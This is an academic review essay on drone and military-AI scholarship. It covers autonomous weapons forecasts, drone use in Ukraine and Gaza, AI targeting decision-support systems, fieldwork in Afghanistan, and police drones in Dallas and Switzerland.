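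The most speculative forecast is Shaw's "autogenic" (self-generated) battle-site. Commanders now mostly send drones to places or people that someone has already judged dangerous. In Shaw's forecast, robots would detect and attack threats themselves, so a battle would begin wherever their sensors found a target. People could still supervise the robots ("on the loop") but would no longer approve each attack ("in the loop"). He fears that citizens would lose control over killing that so few of them took part in.

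*Tracking and targeting* quotes a *New York Times* report on a test off California, in which an experimental missile broke contact with its operators halfway through its flight and selected one of three ships to hit. The Pentagon called the missile semi-autonomous, on the grounds that people were sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions.

Military plans are a risky basis for prediction, partly because the people who write them are often seeking money. Shaw knows this, and wrote on PRIO's blog that whether these futures come true matters less than their present effects, such as attracting research and investment. The Pentagon's later Replicator programme fits that view. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) describes the programme as promising swarms of cooperating, highly autonomous weapons within a few years. But Shaw also makes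 claims about how wars will go, and some of these can be checked against events since 2022.

### Ukraine and the end of the monopoly

Shaw was right about the number of drones. In an April 2026 briefing for the Egmont Institute, Delina Goxho reports that Ukraine expected to build seven million drones that year and that drones were causing about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties. Russian soldiers had stopped moving in large formations and were advancing in twos and threes. Both armies use each drone once, like a shell. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, so they do not cooperate with each other as drones in a swarm do.

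Between the start of the full-scale invasion and April 2025, these short-range drones killed nearly 400 civilians in Ukraine and wounded more than 2,600, most of them in Ukrainian-held territory. Shaw's sources had imagined small drones as an American advantage, but by then both Russia and Ukraine were using them as ordinary weapons.

His account of American power has held up less well. He wrote that US drone pilots could strike distant targets but that those targets could not strike them. In the first week of March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the United Arab Emirates alone detected over a thousand Iranian drones. Each cost about $50,000 to build, while a Patriot missile to shoot one down cost about $4 million, 80 times as much. Ukrainian specialists were helping to protect American bases in Jordan. The bases that were supposed to extend American reach had also become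 targets for an opponent with cheap drones.

Other countries and armed groups have their own drones. Niger, which Shaw names as a small outpost in the American network, has since bought armed drones from Turkey, and the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel drops explosives from commercial models. Shaw did warn that robots were spreading to many states and non-state groups, and that this would disturb an American-led order. But he organised the article around a US empire and so treated the spread of drones as a complication, although it turned out to be the main development.

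### From killer robots to decision-support systems

Several scholars now argue that attention to autonomous weapons has drawn research away from software that armies already use. In *The Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Watts and Ølgaard (2026) compare popular images of military AI with its use in Ukraine and Gaza. They want researchers to look beyond "killer robots" and study how soldiers work with decision-support systems that recommend targets.

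*Military demonstrations as digital spectacles* (Vanderborght and Nadibaidze, 2025) makes the same complaint and examines how two American companies, Palantir and Anduril, advertise such software. Palantir won a US Army contract worth about $178 million in 2024 to build TITAN, a ground system that processes intelligence and supports targeting. Anduril promotes Lattice as a way for one operator to command large numbers of cheap machines. The companies' videos present war as clean and controllable and leave out civilian deaths, faulty equipment and bad decisions. The medical language that Schwarz studied presented drone strikes in much the same way.

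The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support systems matters for policy, because a rule that requires a human decision may do little about software that already leaves the final decision to a person. SIPRI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025) compares their risks and legal problems and examines where existing policies apply to each. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang discuss how far operators trust the software, as well as bad data and technical faults. Any of these problems can lead to a wrongful attack even though records show that a person approved it.

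The main idea was already present in the 2017 articles. Amoore and Raley's analyst, who acts on names put forward by software, is in effect using a decision-support system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) calls a similar arrangement "distributed agency". It adds that some arrangements leave people more room to choose than others. Amoore and Raley offer no method for making that comparison.

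Their special issue contained less about such systems in war. Its other articles covered subjects such as the detection of radicalisation in British hospitals, the tracking of disease outbreaks and the design of camouflage. Wilcox's case involved little software. Shaw concentrated on autonomous robots, which Watts and Ølgaard say should no longer dominate research, although he examined military forecasts critically, as they recommend. Neither he nor Wilcox observed soldiers' daily work with a targeting program, so neither could say how often soldiers reject its recommendations.

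Amoore and Raley distrust the human in the loop as a safeguard, while *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* (Davidovic, 2025) argues that people can control AI weapons in several ways, which policymakers need to distinguish before they can write useful rules. The positions are closer than this contrast suggests, because if important decisions happen while engineers are building and testing a system, people can exercise control then as well as at the moment of attack. For example, an army could forbid its software to treat being male and of military age as a sign of hostile intent, which would affect every later recommendation. The army would also have to check the results, since software can often infer a person's sex and age from other data.

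## Surveillance, long wars and policing

Armed forces use most of their drones to watch people rather than attack them. In *Military drones beyond targeted killing*, a blog post about his article, Borg (2021) argues that research misrepresents what drones do by concentrating on American targeted killings. Derek Gregory made much the same argument in *Drone observations*, on his blog Geographical Imaginations. In June 2025 the British International Studies Association saw a need for a conference panel called *Critical Drone Scholarship beyond the War on Terror* because much of the research still focused on counterterrorism.

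### From watching to killing

Kindervater's *The emergence of lethal surveillance* uses archives to trace the drone's history through the two world wars, the Cold War and the 1990s. She describes how armies came to depend more and more on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and got better at *dynamic targeting*, which means attacking targets they find during a mission. For example, a bomber crew might circle over a road until a missile launcher appears and then bomb it, whereas in a planned attack the crew would take off with the coordinates of a bridge. Dynamic targeting requires constant watching, and it fails if the target leaves before anyone can shoot.

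In the 1990s, one aircraft usually watched and another fired. The Predators that the United States flew over Bosnia and Kosovo carried cameras but no missiles. Arming the Predator combined the two tasks in what Kindervater calls *lethal surveillance*, in which the same system gathers knowledge about people and kills them. *Drones, Afghanistan, and beyond* (Page and Williams, 2021) dates the first American drone strike to 7 October 2001, in Afghanistan.

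This history weakens the claim that drones are radically new but does not refute it. Pilotless aircraft, aerial photography and quick attacks all existed before 2001, but no one had combined them in one machine that could stay overhead for hours. By Kindervater's own account, that combination changed how states make life-and-death decisions.

Gregory praises her for not jumping straight from Britain's experiments with air power in 1920s Iraq to the present. He adds that drones monitored American atomic tests, and that some flew from Indian Springs in Nevada, now Creech Air Force Base, a hub for today's remote operations. The airfield is the same, but the earlier drones weren't used to hunt people. A history built around two trends that meet in the Predator can make such projects look like steps towards it, even though the people who ran them had other purposes.

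Israel used drones for surveillance before it used them for attacks, which is the order Kindervater describes. *An Historical Analysis of Israeli Drone Use, 1971-2014* dates the country's first documented use of drones to 1971. Egyptian air defences had been shooting down Israeli jets, and the air force wanted to gather intelligence without risking its pilots.

Scholars still disagree about how much has changed. Archambault (2021), in *Making Drone Violence Strategic*, rejects the idea that drone warfare is a distinct kind of war and wants to judge armed drones by what they contribute to strategy. Goxho calls the use of drones in Ukraine a "qualitative rupture", but she is comparing it with Predators that circled for hours over Waziristan before firing one missile. She dates the break to the arrival of the cheap, disposable drone, some twenty years after the break that Kindervater questions.

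### Long wars and few deaths at a time

Borg's *Assembling Israeli drone warfare* examines how constant surveillance changes the way a country fights. It traces the growth of the Israeli drone programme, the conditions that allowed it and its effects on the army. Borg draws on actor-network theory, which studies how people and machines change one another, and treats the drone as part of a wider assemblage. Most of the army's drones are unarmed. They circle over an area and supply information that helps other forces find and hit targets.

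Borg argues that these small advantages add up to a strategic one. Commanders can see more, so they can better control the pace of the fighting, which he calls the battle rhythm. Drones have also almost eliminated Israeli casualties in such operations and spread civilian casualties over time. The army can therefore keep up a conflict for years. Borg's example is the Gaza Strip.

Suppose a campaign kills 600 civilians. If they all die in one month, foreign governments will probably demand a ceasefire. If ten die each month for five years, few of the deaths will make the news abroad, and the campaign can continue. Borg thinks drones also help limit the number of deaths, but spreading the deaths out could prolong a conflict even if the total stayed the same.

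It is hard to tell how much of this effect is due to drones, because Israel also introduced the Iron Dome system in 2011, which shoots down rockets and so reduces the pressure on the government to invade. The deaths in Gaza also were not always spread out, since more than 2,000 Palestinians died in seven weeks of war in 2014.

### Gaza since October 2023

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 showed that an army relying on the kind of surveillance Borg describes is vulnerable to an opponent who can disable it cheaply. According to the Jerusalem Institute for Strategy and Security (JISS), small improvised drones damaged Israeli surveillance equipment and helped the attackers to invade on the ground.

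The war that followed was far deadlier than a low-intensity conflict. By autumn 2025 the United Nations had recorded at least 64,656 Palestinians killed, including more than 18,000 children, as Emelie Andersin reports in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*. That is an average of roughly 2,700 deaths a month, counting both civilians and fighters, which is more than in the whole 2014 war.

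Software reportedly helped the army find targets at this speed. Andersin cites reports by +972 Magazine and Local Call that a program called Lavender scored every Palestinian in its data from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. It recommended at least 37,000 targets in the first six weeks, with an error rate of about 10 per cent, which would mean some 3,700 mistakes. For junior militants, the check before a strike sometimes took 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. Another program reportedly alerted the army when a target had gone home to his family.

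Drones supplied some of the data for such systems. Andersin cites a *New York Times* report that an Israeli intelligence unit used facial recognition to identify people in crowds and grainy drone footage. This supports Borg's view that the drone matters most as a source of information, but it also shows that surveillance can aid a fast and very destructive campaign as easily as a slow one.

The war therefore refutes any claim that better surveillance makes a state fight with restraint. Borg claimed only that drones enable long, low-intensity conflicts, which is consistent with Israel's government choosing a different kind of war while it still had drones. His argument may well describe the years before 2023, when the government wanted to contain Gaza and drones made that easier.

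The length of the new war is a harder problem for Borg's argument. The war went on for about two years despite heavy, concentrated casualties and a UN commission's finding that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. If a government can keep fighting under those conditions, it doesn't need to spread out the deaths to sustain a long war. Public anger after 7 October and the supply of foreign weapons may explain the war's length better than drones do.

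Borg's description of the fleet may also soon be outdated. *From Red to Blue-and-White* (Less 2026) cites a report that the army was expected to buy thousands of first-person-view strike drones from the Israeli company XTEND. The line between armed and unarmed drones was already blurred by loitering munitions, which circle while searching for a target and then destroy themselves by crashing into it. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS 2026) lists Israel among the first countries to develop them.

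### What casualty counts leave out

Page and Williams studied a kind of harm that casualty counts don't measure. In autumn 2015, Afghan researchers working for them interviewed 37 men in Lal Pur and Nazian, two border districts of Nangarhar province where drones were very active. Most of the men were subsistence farmers, and eleven were *maliks*, or village leaders. All 37 had seen drones, and 25 had witnessed a strike or reached the site within about an hour.

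None of the men supported the insurgents' political aims, and 13 said drones disrupted the Taliban and other armed groups. One man thought people should be grateful that drones held back the local branch of Islamic State. But drones also left villagers with no safe choice when Taliban fighters demanded food and shelter, which Pashtun custom obliges a host to provide. Families feared a missile if they let the fighters in, but risked being killed as American spies if they refused. One man said the Taliban had killed several people they suspected of planting tracking chips.

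Villagers also avoided gathering, in case a drone crew mistook them for fighters. Weddings and funerals became smaller, and maliks said drone activity stopped them from holding or attending *jirgas*, the councils through which Pashtun communities govern themselves. Page and Williams argue that these institutions had helped communities resist insurgents, so the drones were weakening a local defence against the groups they attacked. A strike that killed one fighter and no civilians could count as a success even if it added to this damage.

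They conclude that many studies of drones rest on wrong assumptions about local conditions. They mainly criticise statistical studies of whether strikes work, including one that treats the Afghan and Pakistani Taliban as a single organisation. They also criticise American military doctrine for describing self-governing districts as "ungoverned".

Page and Williams don't cite any *Security Dialogue* article, and most of the journal's articles on drones make no claims about village politics that the interviews could contradict. Schwarz and Wilcox studied what Americans said, and Kindervater wrote a history of the technology. The criticism applies most to Borg, who judges whether a conflict is sustainable largely by its casualties. In Nangarhar the drones alienated communities that had historical ties to the government in Kabul, and in 2014 the provincial council closed in protest at the government's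 failure to act. A drone campaign can be easy for one side to continue even while it weakens that side's local allies. Israel had no friendly government in Gaza to undermine, so the evidence from Nangarhar limits how far Borg's argument applies elsewhere more than it contradicts his account of Gaza.

During the fieldwork, the researchers couldn't interview women or choose people at random, and they had no similar district without drones for comparison. The Taliban and Islamic State were threatening the same villages, so the interviews can't show how much of the harm came from the drones.

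### The Dallas robot

Some critics expect states to bring home the methods they use abroad. In *Unmanning the Police Manhunt*, Wall describes police drones in the United States as a "boomerang" from foreign wars, although he thinks that war and policing have long been allied. The police killing of Micah Johnson in Dallas looked like a clear example. Johnson, an army reservist who had served in Afghanistan, had killed five police officers and injured nine other people at a Black Lives Matter protest. After two hours of failed negotiations, the police sent in a robot carrying a bomb, a type of robot that American forces had used in Iraq.

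The best-known theoretical work on drones is *Drone Theory* (2015) by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou. In *Theorizing the advent of weaponized drones as techniques of domestic paramilitary policing*, Davis examines three areas of scepticism about how well such theory applies to policing. Such doubts arise in the Dallas case because the police were at the scene, had talked to Johnson and knew what he had done, whereas Chamayou's drone operator watches a stranger in another country and tries to predict what he will do.

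Davis still sees the armed police drone as a defining part of an emerging neoliberal way of ruling that he calls "governance", in which police forces become increasingly paramilitary. One killing is weak evidence for a change on that scale. Records of what police forces buy and how they train would be a better test.

In *Deadly Force*, Bradley (2019) looks for the origins of the Dallas killing in the seventeenth century. He starts from a puzzle in social contract theory, which explains government as a bargain between rulers and ruled. For Thomas Hobbes, subjects obey a ruler in return for protection, but in wartime the ruler asks them to risk their lives. Jean-Jacques Rousseau later answered that a citizen's life is partly a conditional gift from the state, which may ask for it back. Chamayou argues that drones let modern governments avoid this problem by fighting without asking their own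 citizens to die.

Bradley replies that the bargain exposes citizens to death in peacetime too. Rousseau applied his argument to the death penalty, and wrote that the state executes a criminal less as a citizen than as an enemy. Hobbes went further and held that a ruler could kill even an innocent subject without wronging them, because subjects have authorised everything the ruler does. His example was the biblical leader Jephthah, who vowed to sacrifice whatever first came to meet him at home. His daughter came first, and she consented to her death.

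Hobbes also defended the Athenians for banishing powerful men over harm they might do in the future. Bradley sees this as a forerunner of the pre-emptive reasoning behind drone strikes, which resembles the language of risk that Kessler and Werner studied. By this logic, Johnson, like any other citizen, had authorised the state to kill him, and his death was a sacrifice for the political life of the community.

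The argument is too broad, since it would apply just as well if an officer had shot Johnson with a rifle. It also fits American law poorly. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed police to use deadly force when they have probable cause to believe that a suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. Johnson had just killed five people, so he is a weak example of a state's power over the innocent. Bradley's better evidence is an Amnesty International report, which found that none of the 50 states met international standards on lethal force and that nine had no law on it.

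Police chief David Brown said that options other than the robot would have put his officers in grave danger. But sending a robot also gives officers less reason to kill immediately, because it keeps them out of danger. Seth Stoughton, a law professor and former police officer, said that once lethal force is justified, the choice of weapon makes no legal difference, but that police should avoid such force when they can. A robot that can carry explosives to a cornered man might instead carry something to disable him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes arming police robots even with tasers or pepper spray. It reports that in 2022 San Francisco became the first city to ban its police from using robots for deadly force.

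### Police drones in daily use

Klauser (2022), in *Policing with the drone*, studied much more ordinary police work, following the police of the Swiss canton of Neuchâtel as they planned to buy a new drone. He and a doctoral student had access to the working group responsible, and the study drew on ten interviews and observation of sales presentations, training sessions and flights with older models. Klauser examines the air as a place where the police work, something they have to control, and a position from which they can act on people below.

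The police officers talked most about the wind. One model could take pictures in winds of up to 40 kilometres an hour. Trees and bridges hid what was underneath them, and batteries ran down. Officers had to follow the drone on foot because the law required them to keep it in sight, and they could not normally fly it over crowds. Everyone nearby could also hear that the police had sent up a drone.

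The Neuchâtel drones could watch only a small area for a short time, which complicates a common view of police drones. In a thesis on police forces in England and Wales, Coliandris finds that critical social scientists tend to associate drones with surveillance that is "always on" and threatens privacy.

The officers played down the threat to privacy, but their interviews give some reason to doubt them. One said that people couldn't recognise much in drone pictures. Another wanted to film the onlookers at fires, because arsonists often stay to watch. Filming them would be of little use if the pictures didn't show who was there.

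Klauser's evidence is also limited because his interviews took place between June 2016 and July 2017, before the canton approved the 60,000 francs for the new drone in September 2018. Much of the article therefore records what the police expected from the new drone. He did observe some uses of drones, such as photographing a local prison so that officers could plan for an escape. Davis and Bradley drew large conclusions about the state from one extraordinary night, while Klauser had long contact with a police force that had bought most of its earlier drones to photograph car accidents.

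PRIO's blog for the journal has also carried a post on everyday counterterrorism policing in Ghana, but a closer comparison is van der Maarel's 2025 study in *Critical Studies on Security*. *'Drones for good'* finds that members of the Dutch police drone team felt distant from "real" operations and from their duty to serve and protect. They stayed committed to the job partly by thinking of the drone as a force for good. Klauser says less about how flying a drone changes the way officers see their work.

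The Neuchâtel police also worried about other people's drones. Their working group admitted that the police couldn't identify or intercept a drone in flight. Police in Geneva were waiting for permission to use two young eagles against drones, and those in the canton of Vaud had bought guns that fire nets. The public shared some of this concern. In a 2015 Swiss poll that Klauser cites, 72 per cent of people supported police drones, but only 32 per cent supported hobby drones.

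*Droneland*, Bradley and Cerella's (2019) introduction to the two Dallas articles, argues that scholars should study citizens who fly drones as well as those whom drones watch. It mentions the drone that allegedly disrupted hundreds of flights at London's Gatwick Airport in December 2018. The Dallas articles focus on the state's use of drones, but *Collectiveillance and the sociotechnical politics of protest drones* examines citizens who fly them, through 69 interviews conducted during Israel's anti-government protests of 2023 to 2025. A group of volunteers filmed the crowds from the air, and their footage became central to the movement's public image.
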